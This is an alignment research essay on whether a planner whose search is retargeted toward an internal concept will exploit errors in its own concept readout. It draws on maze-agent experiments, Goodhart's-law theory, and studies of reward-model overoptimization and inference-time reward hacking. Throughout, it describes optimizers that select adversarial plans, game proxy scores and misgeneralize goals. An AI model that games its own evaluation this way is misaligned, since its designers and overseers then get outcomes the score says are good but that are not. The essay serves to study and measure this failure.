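# Testing whether a planner exploits its own concept when its search is retargeted

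## What it means for a planner to exploit its own concept

Some proposals for aligning AI systems with their designers' intentions rely on retargeting, which changes what a trained agent pursues by editing its internal goal representation or its objective, without ordinary retraining. For example, researchers would find the part of the model that registers whether an outcome respects the user's wishes and make the agent's planning aim at what that part registers. Such an edit can fail through self-exploitation. In this failure, the planner chooses a plan that its own network scores high for the concept, but when the agent carries out the plan, the real outcome lacks the concept.

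Researchers can study this without waiting for very capable systems, because small ones already contain all the parts. A mouse in a maze is enough to introduce those parts.

### The parts of a maze agent

The mouse stands on a grid with walls and a piece of cheese. A neural network controls whether it moves up, down, left or right. The network takes in a list of numbers (here the pixels of a picture of the maze), multiplies and adds them in successive layers, and outputs one score per move. The multipliers, called weights, start out random. Training then gradually adjusts them until the outputs earn a high reward, for instance by getting the mouse to the cheese quickly.

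A network's activations are the numbers it computes between input and output as it processes a particular maze. The activations at a given stage of the calculation form a latent state, which is the network's internal representation of a situation. Training, not an engineer, determines what each number in the latent state stands for. Interpretability is the research field concerned with working out those meanings afterwards.

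Some agents also contain a world model, which predicts the results of a sequence of actions. The mouse's world model takes the current latent state and a move, and predicts the next latent state. Feeding each prediction back in extends the forecast to twenty moves without the mouse taking a step. A planner, or search, generates candidate plans, uses these forecasts to score them, and keeps the best. With four moves to choose from, there are 4<sup>20</sup> plans of twenty moves, about 1.1 trillion, so a planner looks at only a small fraction of them and needs a way to pick the promising ones.

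The planner also needs something to score. If researchers want the mouse to end up at the cheese, they can collect latent states from thousands of mazes, label each by whether the mouse is touching the cheese, and train a probe on them. A probe is a small classifier or regressor that reads a concept off a network's activations. The simplest kind takes a weighted sum of the latent state's entries and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The score it gives a state is the concept readout. Sometimes a probe is unnecessary because a channel inside the network already carries the information. *Searching for Goals* summarizes work by Mini and colleagues (2023), who altered a maze-solving agent's behaviour by editing an internal feature that tracked the true goal imperfectly.

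A probe is trained on a certain range of mazes, and its accuracy on those mazes is easy to measure. On an off-distribution latent state, meaning one unlike those the training mazes produce, its output could be anything. A planner that searches for high scores has no built-in reason to stay within the training range.

### Pointing the search at a concept

The alignment researcher John Wentworth stated the retargeting idea in its simplest form in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). He had noticed that many alignment schemes come with a remark, almost as an afterthought, that good interpretability tools would make them work much better. He argued that with tools that good, researchers could drop the schemes. They would instead identify the model's internal concept for the target they want and its internal search process, then rewire the search, or set its input, so that it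 pursues that concept.

Retargeting a planner's search relies on two assumptions. The first is a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that a capable model ends up with internal concepts roughly like the ones people use. The second is that training produces a general-purpose search inside the model, which can be given many different goals.

Wentworth thought the main benefit of the edit was that setting the internal target directly eliminates the inner alignment problem, in which a system trained on one objective may end up pursuing another that correlated with it during training. The outer alignment problem, choosing a target whose pursuit people would welcome, remains. He thought researchers would probably have to compose the target in the model's internal language, since no single concept there may match it, and he guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express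 this way than "human values". They would probably also have to repeat the edit throughout training, while the search was still only partly formed. He did not think the basic scheme was robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could mean losing everything.

Wentworth defines a general-purpose search as one that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves the goal or scores well on it. The definition was a follow-up, written because many readers took "search" to mean listing whole plans and throwing out the bad ones, and it allows other methods. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store finds a free hour in her calendar and then picks whichever shop is close to where she will be, without considering every possible trip. *Searching for Search* likewise describes people as searching over compressed versions of a problem, or over its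 constraints, more than over finished candidates.

Wentworth's favourite example is a maze. Without the walls, the shortest route to the cheese would be a straight line, and the length of that line is a usable heuristic for which corridor to try first. Dropping constraints like this, known as problem relaxation, works for any start and end point, which is why he thinks a search can be both efficient and general. The goal is just an input, so the same search can look for something else when given a different one.

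A planner can exploit its own concept at the last step of the proposal, when the search starts to maximize that internal concept. One commenter on the post listed how concepts behave in edge cases among the open problems. A concept can meet edge cases because the system keeps learning, or because the system considers an inventive plan whose outcome is unlike anything the concept was fitted to.

### The question stated formally

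Write *a* for a plan, *M*(*a*) for the latent state that the world model predicts after the plan, and *c* for the concept readout. The planner considers a set of candidates *A* and picks

*a*\* = argmax over *a* in *A* of *c*(*M*(*a*)),

that is, the candidate whose predicted outcome scores highest. Now write *W*(*a*) for what really happens when the agent executes the plan, and *C* for the concept itself, with *C*(*W*(*a*)) equal to 1 if the mouse really is at the cheese and 0 if it is not. Self-exploitation occurs when *c*(*M*(*a*\*)) is high and *C*(*W*(*a*\*)) is 0. The chosen plan is then an adversarial plan, one that the model predicts will succeed and that fails when executed. A genuine plan succeeds when executed.

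Nothing in this definition requires an intention to deceive. The "self" in self-exploitation means only that the readout comes from the planner's own network.

Error can enter at two places, and a little algebra separates them. Let *E*(*W*(*a*)) be the latent state that the network computes when it observes the real outcome. Then

*c*(*M*(*a*)) − *C*(*W*(*a*)) = [*c*(*M*(*a*)) − *c*(*E*(*W*(*a*)))] + [*c*(*E*(*W*(*a*))) − *C*(*W*(*a*))].

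The left side is the amount by which the planner's score overstates the truth. The first bracket on the right is the contribution of the world model *M*. For example, a plan might send the mouse into a thin wall because *M* wrongly predicts that it will pass through and come out beside the cheese. The predicted state scores 0.98, but the readout correctly gives the real state, with the mouse stuck behind the wall, a score of 0.05. The second bracket is the contribution of the readout *c*. For example, the mouse might walk to a yellow block, exactly as predicted, when *c* has learned to detect "next to something yellow". The predicted state scores 0.98 and the real state scores 0.97, although there is no cheese nearby.

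A researcher can tell forecast errors from readout errors by running the plan and applying the readout again to what the network then observes. The separation is imperfect because a faulty forecast may be a latent state that no real maze could produce, and the readout may give that state a high score for no identifiable reason. The algebra assigns this case to *M*, although both the forecast and the readout contributed to the error.

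### Why a strong search might find the errors

Suppose the mouse's probe gives a falsely high score to one predicted outcome in a thousand. A planner that compares five plans will rarely encounter such an error, but one that compares a million will encounter about a thousand and cannot distinguish them from real successes by score. If real successes are rare, or if the errors score slightly higher, the planner will probably choose a plan with a falsely high score. Comparing more options therefore selects more strongly for scoring errors, an effect called the optimizer's curse.

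Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, developed the point in 2022 with a story about a schoolboy. The boy's mother wants him to work hard, and gets him to care above all else about doing what she would evaluate as working hard. He chooses plans by consulting his mental model of her. At first this goes well, but as he grows cleverer, small faults in the model begin to affect his choices. For example, his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so the model rates plans that keep him near the gym teacher slightly too high. Much later he finds that scribbling a certain string of symbols on a blackboard, with his head tilted at the right angle, makes the model return ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. Throughout the story, he exploits his own model of his mother without tampering with her actual judgment.

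Turner applied the same reasoning to an agent with a human-like concept of diamonds, whose plans score higher the more strongly that concept activates. A wide enough search would settle on whatever objects activate the concept most strongly, and these need not be diamonds. This is self-exploitation through the readout *c*. Capping the score does not obviously help, since bad plans may share the top score with good ones.

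We can expect such faults in any learned score, because people who search for them can find pictures that a capable image classifier misreads and a person identifies at a glance, and game-playing agents have comparable blind spots. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) names two conditions that make a main system more likely to exploit a "helper", a learned component that assists in overseeing it. The main system has an incentive to exploit the helper, above all when the helper supplies the signal that the main system optimizes, and it has the computing power to develop an exploit. A helper whose output has little to do with the main system's goal is safer. Retargeting exposes the concept readout to exploitation because the readout's score becomes the planner's goal.

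Turner accepted one limit on his claim. A correspondent pointed out that a planner has nothing to exploit if it gives a score of 1 to sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one exact way, and 0 to every other plan. Turner agreed and narrowed his claim to plans that the designers could not have written down themselves, which are the plans people want a planner for.

### Why an agent might not go looking for them

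Turner also made the best-known argument on the other side. His story has a second boy, who cares about working hard itself. This boy also rates plans, and sometimes rates them wrongly, but he has no interest in finding a plan that fools him, because he wouldn't be working hard while he fooled himself. In Turner's picture, values like his guide the search, whereas the other boy's search aims at a high evaluation.

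The argument becomes stronger for an agent that can reflect on its own thinking, because such an agent chooses which plans to consider as well as which to execute. It can predict that searching every possible plan would end in one that merely looks good, and it can choose not to search that way. One commenter imagined asking an evaluator to rate the plan "search everything and do whatever I would rate highest", which a competent evaluator would rate low.

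An agent can also exploit its own concept less without reflecting on the problem. Its plans usually come from a part of the network that has learned to propose plans like those that worked before, and its evaluations are most accurate on those past successes. When the proposals are better, the agent has to compare fewer of them, so it selects less for errors in its evaluations. A person choosing among three research projects may pick the wrong one, but with so few options, they are unlikely to pick it because of an extreme error in judgment.

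Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, was not convinced that this avoids the problem. He argued that generating only two or three plans does not by itself make an agent safer, because something selected those plans, and one then has to ask how. He also doubted that a directly held goal is free of exploitable errors. For example, an agent that values diamonds and runs many diamond factories might find a process that saves a little energy but leaves some impurities in the stones. At that scale even a 0.001% saving is large, so the agent has good reason to ask exactly how impure a diamond can be. Its search for efficiency then pushes it toward the edges of its concept of a diamond, without anyone intending to deceive.

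According to another reply, the disagreement is about whose concept counts. A programmer wants diamonds as she understands them, but the agent pursues diamonds as it represents them. Where the two concepts differ, the programmer will see an exploited loophole in what is, by the agent's own standard, a clever way of making diamonds.

That reply applies differently to the two brackets above. An agent that pursues real outcomes under its own concept has a reason to correct a faulty forecast, since a mouse stuck behind a wall gets no cheese by any standard. It has no comparable reason to correct the readout, because a yellow block is a success by the readout's standard. So even if Turner is right about motivation, the protection is mainly against errors in *M*, and it is imperfect. Turner conceded as much when a correspondent imagined the hard-working boy reading some popular neuroscience and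 asking a friend to operate on his brain to cure his distractibility. The boy could make that mistake, though he would not be seeking it out.

The two boys are easier to tell apart as characters than as algorithms. Turner offered a rough program for the agent with good values. It starts from a plan to do nothing, samples five modifications, accepts one that raises the predicted amount of diamond as its internal diamond value rates it, and repeats until no proposal improves the plan. Shah observed that this program also consists of a planner that proposes plans and an evaluator that rates their predicted consequences. In the notation above, it climbs *c*(*M*(*a*)). It differs from an exhaustive maximizer in where its proposals come from and in how far it climbs, and an experimenter can vary both. Experimenters cannot yet easily reproduce the reflective agent, so a plain planner that exploits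 its own readout would confirm the worry about retargeted search but would not refute Turner's claim about reflective agents.

### Whether there is a search to retarget

Shah had earlier suggested, in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, that trained models may contain no retargetable search at all. A system limited to 10<sup>15</sup> operations cannot compare 10<sup>100</sup> plans. It may compare ten, or a million, but then the result depends mostly on how it produces those candidates, and a new criterion for choosing among them may change little. Mark Xu, another commenter, gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with heuristics specialized for winning. Those heuristics, and its stored table of endgames, would be useless if the goal were to hold as many pawns as possible. Xu expected specialized systems to outperform general ones by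 large factors.

Wentworth replied that relaxation generates heuristics automatically, and that many heuristics depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal. He pictured a system that repeatedly calls one search routine on sub-problems, and he would retarget only the outermost call. Shah granted that retargeting could work on such a system, but he still expected real systems to rely on specialized knowledge, with search in a minor role.

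Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* disputes the familiar argument that training favours search because a search procedure with a simple objective is a compact program. He argued that compactness counts for much less when a program must run on a fixed amount of computation, as present networks must. In his view, gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, does not strongly reward short programs, and search uses computation and memory that a better direct policy could have used. He later conceded that relaxation is a strong argument for searches of Wentworth's type. The evidence from actual networks is recent. *Searching for Goals* reports long-horizon planning inside an agent that nobody had given a planner, but in an environment where retargeting is infeasible.

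This doubt matters less for self-exploitation than for Wentworth's proposal. As one commenter noted, the proposal also covers systems whose programmers build the search by hand and run it over a learned world model, where a search is known to exist. But the doubt does affect how to interpret a reassuring result. If an edited agent never fools its own concept, its readout may be sound, or its old heuristics may have left it unable to search for the new goal.

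### What a test needs

A test therefore has to begin with a search that has been shown to work for the new goal. The mouse should find cheese in mazes where its default behaviour fails to, and it should succeed because the planner compared alternatives. A network that only repeats habits from training is not searching, though its failures may still be interesting.

The search must also optimize a concept readout taken from the agent's own network. If the planner instead maximizes the true distance to the cheese, supplied by the simulator, its failures reveal errors in the world model but not in the concept. Measuring a probe's accuracy on a fixed set of mazes is also not enough, because no planner has searched for states where the probe is wrong.

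Experimenters have to vary the search budget, meaning how hard the planner optimizes, while keeping everything else the same. They can measure it in candidates, iterations, or distance from the agent's default behaviour. Any learned readout makes some mistakes, so one failed plan proves little. If the score keeps rising from ten candidates to a thousand to a hundred thousand while fewer of the chosen plans end at the cheese, selection is producing the failures. If the score and the real success rate rise together, the readout has remained reliable up to the largest budget tested.

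Lastly, the experiment needs an independent check of the real outcome, one that played no part in choosing the plan and does not share the readout's errors. A second probe trained on the same activations and labels is a poor choice, since it may well have learned "next to something yellow" too. In the maze, the check can use the simulator's record of where the mouse and the cheese are. No such record exists for a concept like "respects the user's wishes", and there the check may be harder to build than the rest of the experiment.

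## Theory: how selection widens the gap between predicted and real success

Raising the search budget step by step produces two curves, one for the score that the planner predicted for its chosen plans and one for the real success that the independent check recorded. A gap opens between them even when extra search only improves real success, so the shape of the real-success curve matters more than its distance from the predicted one.

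A small model shows why. Let *U* = *c*(*M*(*a*)) be the readout of a candidate plan *a*, *V* = *C*(*W*(*a*)) be how fully the real outcome has the concept, and *E* be the error, so that *U* = *V* + *E*. *E* is the sum of the two brackets from earlier, so it includes both bad forecasts and bad readings. For now, *V* can take any value, although the actual check only passes or fails an outcome. The planner draws *n* candidates at random from its default behaviour and executes the one with the highest *U*, a method called best-of-*n* sampling.

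### Errors that behave like ordinary noise

Suppose that *V* and *E* are independent and that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest of 100 draws from that distribution averages 2.51. *U* is the sum of *V* and *E*, so its standard deviation is √2, and the best *U* among 100 candidates averages √2 × 2.51, or about 3.55. Because *V* and *E* have the same distribution, each contributes half of that on average, so the chosen plan's expected *V* is about 1.77.

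The planner therefore predicts 3.55 and gets 1.77. A plan picked at random has an expected *V* of 0. Selecting from 10 candidates raises the expected *V* to 1.09, from 1,000 to 2.29, and from a million to 3.44. The gap between predicted and real success grows exactly as fast as real success does, so searching more candidates improves the expected result even though the planner overestimates it by more.

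With a noisier readout, *V* accounts for a smaller share of the gain in predicted score, but the real value of the selected candidate still rises with *n*. When both variables are normal, that share is Var(*V*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*E*)). If the error has a standard deviation of 3, the share is one tenth, and the best of 100 candidates has a predicted score of 7.9 and a real value of 0.79.

### Errors that are rare and large

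Now let *E* be 10 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise, and keep *V* as before. This readout is much better than the noisy one by the usual measures. It is exactly right for 999 plans in 1,000, and its correlation with *V* is 0.95, compared with 0.71 when the error is a standard normal.

The result depends on how many candidates in the pool have the error. With probability 0.999<sup>*n*</sup> none does, and the planner picks the plan that is actually best. If exactly one does, the planner picks it, because its score is near 10 while the best score among the others is around 3. Its *V* averages 0, like that of any random plan. If several have the error, the planner picks the one with the highest *V* among them, which averages 0.56 for two and 0.85 for three.

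A pool of 1,000 candidates has a 0.368 chance of being error-free, and the best *V* in such a pool averages 3.24, which contributes 1.19. Pools with a single flawed candidate, another 37% of cases, contribute nothing. Pools with two or more contribute about 0.18, for a total of 1.37.

| Candidates | Chance of an error-free pool | Best *V* in an error-free pool | Expected *V* of the chosen plan | Expected *U* of the chosen plan |
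|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.62 |
| 100 | 0.905 | 2.51 | 2.27 | 3.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 3.24 | 1.37 | 7.69 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 3.85 | 1.50 | 11.50 |

*V* peaks because each extra candidate improves the best error-free plan a little less than the one before, but has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of carrying the error and displacing whatever the search had found. The two effects balance at about 130 candidates, where the expected *V* is about 2.29. Beyond that, searching more candidates lowers the expected *V* while the predicted score keeps climbing.

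The last row shows *V* recovering after a low of about 0.9 near 3,000 candidates. By 10,000 candidates, about ten plans carry the error, and all ten have the same bonus, so the planner is again choosing among them by *V*. *V* needs more than 50,000 candidates to return to its earlier peak. The recovery also depends on every error having the same size. If some errors were 10 and a few were 20, the search would start selecting plans with the larger error, and *V* would fall again.

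### The Goodhart effects

Such failures are named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens.

The noise example is a case of regressional Goodhart. Selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal, so the winner's real value falls short of its score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, and notes that this is the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to beat, since one can estimate the shortfall and discount for it. Halving every score in the noise example makes the predictions right on average, but it doesn't change the ranking, so the planner still picks the same plan.

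Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. The measure may have been only an approximation that fitted the observed range, or the relationship itself may change past a boundary, as when the wind exceeds what an instrument was built for and its readings come out too low. Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model of such a change adds one constant to the measure below a threshold and a different constant above it. The rare-error example fits this model almost perfectly, because the true value equals the score below about 5 and the score minus 10 above that. *Embedded Agency* compares the two effects to interpolation and extrapolation, and argues that the extremal one is harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply as optimization increases.

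Causal Goodhart requires an intervention. A teacher who alters her students' grades raises the grades without teaching anyone anything, and a mouse that could drag a yellow block to its own side would similarly raise the cheese readout without getting any cheese. Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent whose own goals lead it to exploit the measure. Despite the similar name, an adversarial plan needs no such agent, because a planner that simply maximizes its readout can produce one through extremal Goodhart.

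### How the tails of the error decide the outcome

Whether real success keeps rising depends largely on how often very large errors occur compared with very large true values. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analysed this for the same sum of value and error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed, as with financial returns, if the probability of exceeding a level *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential in *x*. They modelled search as accepting only plans whose *U* exceeds a threshold, and asked what happens to the average *V* as the threshold rises without limit.

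If the error is heavy-tailed, independent of *V*, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than *V*, the average *V* returns to that of an unselected plan as selection gets stronger. The most likely way to reach a very high score is then a single very large error, and a plan with such an error is otherwise ordinary. If the independent error instead has a light enough tail and *V* has no upper limit, the average *V* grows without bound.

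The rare-error example falls under the reassuring half of this result, because an error that never exceeds 10 has no heavy tail. *V* eventually grows past every level, but only after a long fall. That fall may occur at the search budgets a real planner uses, so an experimenter can learn little about those budgets from a theorem about unlimited search.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise trace the outcome to the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal. They distinguish a weak law, where over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong law, where it is harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds a benign case, where the goal has the heavier tail and optimization stays useful.

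Independence matters as much as the tails do, as a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows. Let *V* be standard normal. Let the error be normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when *V* lies between −1 and 1, and 0 otherwise. The readout is unbiased at every value of *V* and no tail is heavy. Even so, the average *V* of the selected plans stays bounded as the threshold rises, because the readout scores excellent plans exactly and can greatly overestimate only mediocre ones. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but direct calculation gives 1, the upper edge of the range in which errors occur. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the problem formally without assuming independence.

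For a concept that an outcome either has or lacks, the readout's error necessarily depends on the real outcome. A readout that runs from 0 to 1 cannot overstate a real success, so every overestimate falls on a failure. Suppose one in 100 of a mouse's candidate plans reaches the cheese and scores 0.98, one in 1,000 ends beside a yellow block and scores 0.99, and the rest score near 0. The highest-scoring of 10 candidates reaches the cheese 9% of the time. This rises to 57% with 100 candidates and peaks at about 72% near 240, then falls to 37% with 1,000. With 10,000 candidates, the mouse almost always ends up at the yellow block, and searching further does not help because none of the plans that end there reach the cheese.

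If the yellow block scored 0.97 instead, the success rate would rise steadily toward 100%. A difference of 0.02 in the score of one plan in 1,000 is enough to change the outcome, but it would barely affect the result of an ordinary accuracy test on a fixed set of mazes.

### Measuring how hard a search pushes

Counting candidates works for best-of-*n*, but a planner that improves one plan through many small adjustments has no *n*. Researchers therefore often measure how far the optimized policy is from the default one. A policy is the rule by which a system produces its outputs. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over outputs from the optimized policy, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each output is under that policy than under the default. It is 0 when the two policies are the same, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

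For best-of-*n* the divergence has an exact formula. Rank every possible candidate by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A random candidate's rank *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, whereas the best of *n* has density *n u*<sup>*n*−1</sup>. The logarithm of the ratio is log *n* + (*n* − 1) log *u*, and the winner's log *u* averages −1/*n*. Hence

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

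That gives 1.4 nats for 10 candidates, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites the expression as an upper bound. The divergence equals this bound when no two candidates can tie.

The square root of the KL divergence, written *d*, is a convenient horizontal axis for plotting predicted and real success. In the noise example, both curves are nearly straight on this axis because the largest of *n* standard normal draws grows roughly as √(2 log *n*) and the KL grows roughly as log *n*. A curve that bends downward indicates a problem worse than ordinary noise.

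KL has two weaknesses as a budget. First, it is hard to compare across search methods, because a policy can change a great deal in ways unrelated to the score. A mouse that learned to walk in pointless circles would increase its KL without optimizing anything. Second, a limit on KL doesn't protect against heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues proved that if scores under the default policy are heavy-tailed, then for any target average score, some policy reaches it with a KL arbitrarily close to 0. That policy almost always behaves normally, but very occasionally produces an output with an extremely high score.

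They also looked for such tails in two open reward models, networks trained to predict how highly people would rate a response. Scores on text from a chat model looked roughly normal. A direct search for high-scoring token sequences found text with modest rewards that the chat model would almost never write. Mixing the best of it into 1% of outputs would have raised the reward by less than 0.03 while moving the output distribution about 13 nats away from the chat model's. This is decent evidence that scores from those two models have light tails, but it doesn't cover the error in the scores, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible text.

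### The gold-score experiments

Plotting the real-success curve requires judging thousands of outputs, and human judgments at that scale are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the output of one large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the truth and called it the gold score. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as the better one. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and measured the gold score of the results.

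They optimized in two ways. One was best-of-*n*. The other was reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the language model's own weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In both cases the proxy score went on rising while the gold score rose and then fell. With *R* for the gain in gold score, the fitted curves were

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*, and

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning,

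where α and β depend on the method and on the proxy's size and training data. Setting the slope to zero puts the best-of-*n* peak at *d* = α/2β, with a gain of α²/4β, and all of the gain is gone by *d* = α/β. For reinforcement learning the peak is at *d* = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup>. The logarithmic form has an infinite slope at the origin, and Gao and colleagues say it probably fails there.

The best-of-*n* formula predicted gold scores well beyond the data used to choose it. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing data up to *n* = 1,000, a KL of about 6 nats, and it still fit well at *n* = 60,000, about 10 nats. The coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size, and larger proxies had a smaller β. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Increasing the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters barely changed the KL at which the gold score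 peaked. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-*n* for the same effect, so Gao and colleagues advise against comparing methods by KL. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted gold score against proxy score.

They attribute the shortfall of α below the slope of the proxy curve to the regressional effect, and β mostly to the extremal one. Their argument relies on the formula that divides the gain by variance. If the noise is independent and either normal or tightly bounded, the gold score can only rise with the proxy score. The gold score fell, so either the noise broke those conditions or some other effect was at work. They attribute the fall to the extremal effect, giving the example of a proxy that has learned that longer answers are better and keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. Kwa and colleagues found no heavy tails in the models they examined,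 so they favour a dependence between error and value. The two explanations are compatible, since answers that score well on the proxy for the wrong reason may be worse answers for that same reason. But the rare-error example shows that independent errors can also make the gold score fall, so the curve alone is not enough to identify the cause.

The gold model is a flawed stand-in for human judgment, and the experiments cannot detect flaws that it shares with the proxies. The proxy was also a separate network from the language model, so these curves describe exploitation of another network's score. Curves for planners inside learned world models, and for language models optimized against probes of their own activations, have to come from other experiments.

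### What has changed since 2025

The rise and fall also occurs with other methods. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports a similar decline at high KL for direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without building a separate reward model. The problem apparently does not depend on having an explicit score.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) list four shapes that the true-reward curve can take under best-of-*n* and related methods: it rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. They call the peak of the rise-and-fall curve the hacking threshold. To test this, they made a proxy that equalled the true reward except among the top-scoring responses, where they reversed the relationship. Even when the reversal covered only the top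 5%, a well-tuned softer selection rule gave about 10% more true reward than taking the highest-scoring response, once there were about 50 or more candidates.

They claim to prove that the curve has at most one turning point whenever the true reward is bounded. The curve in the rare-error example turns twice, at about 130 candidates and near 3,000, and cutting *V* off at −5 and 5 to make it bounded hardly changes the numbers, so the claim looks too strong. It therefore makes sense to test budgets well past the first peak or dip. Their tuning procedure needs true rewards for a sample of outputs. If an experimenter uses the independent check to set *n* this way, the final verdict needs fresh outcomes, because the check has already helped choose the plan.

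Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable optimizer of a fixed objective tends toward catastrophic outcomes. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and constraining the optimizer to the right degree gives valuable results.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) followed up most directly on the 2022 experiments. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, they studied how much search a given amount of training data can support, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to determine. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they tried best-of-*n* with up to 8,192 candidates and recorded the peak gold score. With *M* comparisons, the peak grew roughly as √(log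 *M*), which explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels were free of noise. For the smallest proxy, log *M* fitted almost as well, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than the fact that it is slow.

Their theory gives an intuitive reason. *M* comparisons include at most 2*M* responses. If the quality of one response carries no information about any other, a policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2*M*, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only as √(2 log 2*M*). Going from 1,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises this bound on expected quality from about 3.9 standard deviations to about 4.9. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow in proportion to log *M*, since a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimization.

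A probe trained on labelled latent states faces a similar problem, with labels in place of comparisons. The bound does not apply to it directly, because the probe generalizes from one state to another. But if a probe fails at 1,000 candidates, an experimenter should not expect a modest increase in labels to make it safe at 100,000.

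## Experiments that edit the goal representation of maze agents

Editing a concept inside an agent's own network has been studied most in a real version of the maze mouse. Its mazes come from Procgen, a collection of simple video games that generate a new level for every episode. Several researchers have edited the activations of the mouse's network to send it somewhere new.

The agent is a single policy network with no separate planner, so these experiments mostly test whether an internal edit can redirect behaviour, not what a search would do after the edit.

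### The mouse's habits

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network with 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers that controls a mouse in a maze. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every point of an image, so its output forms a rough map of the maze. The network sees the whole maze as a 64×64 colour picture, has no memory, and chooses among five actions (moving in one of four directions or staying put). Another team had trained it with reinforcement learning on 100,000 mazes for 200 million steps. The mouse earned a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which also ended the episode.

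In every training maze, the cheese was somewhere in the 5×5 area at the top right. When researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes navigated competently to the top right instead. This failure is called goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something its designers did not intend.

To learn when the mouse goes to the cheese and when it goes to the corner, Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 runs in mazes where the two routes split at some square, which they call the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the runs. A regression predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time from three distances: from the cheese to the top-right corner, from the decision square to the cheese in steps, and from the decision square to the cheese in a straight line. The mouse was more likely to go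 to the cheese when the straight-line distance was short, which suggests that its choice didn't depend only on how far it had to walk.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals, which become active in different circumstances. This complicates Wentworth's picture, in which researchers can simply replace one goal with another. An edit to this network strengthens or weakens one of several influences, while the others keep operating.

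### Channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around and found 11 channels whose high values moved with it. In channel 55, for example, the activations are positive near the cheese and mostly negative elsewhere.

A channel can track the cheese's position without affecting what the mouse does, so the researchers tested the 11 channels by resampling. To resample the channels while the mouse is in maze A, the experimenter runs the network on a different maze, B, copies the values of the 11 channels, and inserts them into the run on A. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, copying from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Copying from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese were there.

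Across 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in B was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 40% is low partly because the new cheese position often calls for the same move as the old one, the mouse sometimes ignores the cheese anyway, and the rest of the network still registers the true position. The 11% is a bigger problem, because it means that the channels also carry something other than the cheese's position.

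A finer measurement supports the same conclusion. In 30 mazes, Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square, and repeated the procedure with 11 other randomly chosen channels.

| Channels resampled | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese changes the effect of resampling the cheese-tracking channels and not of the others, as the hypothesis predicts. But most of the effect for the cheese-tracking channels occurs even when the cheese has not moved. Mini and colleagues call the result somewhat weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely right. They suspect they picked channels with an unusually large influence on behaviour, which would raise both numbers in the first row. They also note that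 an average like this cannot distinguish many trivial changes from a few at important junctions.

### Steering with one activation

The best-known result comes from editing a single number. The experimenter picks a target square, sets the matching cell in channel 55 to +5.5 at every step, and lets the rest of the network compute the move as usual. The mouse often walks to the target and ignores the real cheese. The aim is approximate because the channel's 16×16 grid does not line up with the 25×25 game board. The team tuned the value 5.5 by hand on one maze.

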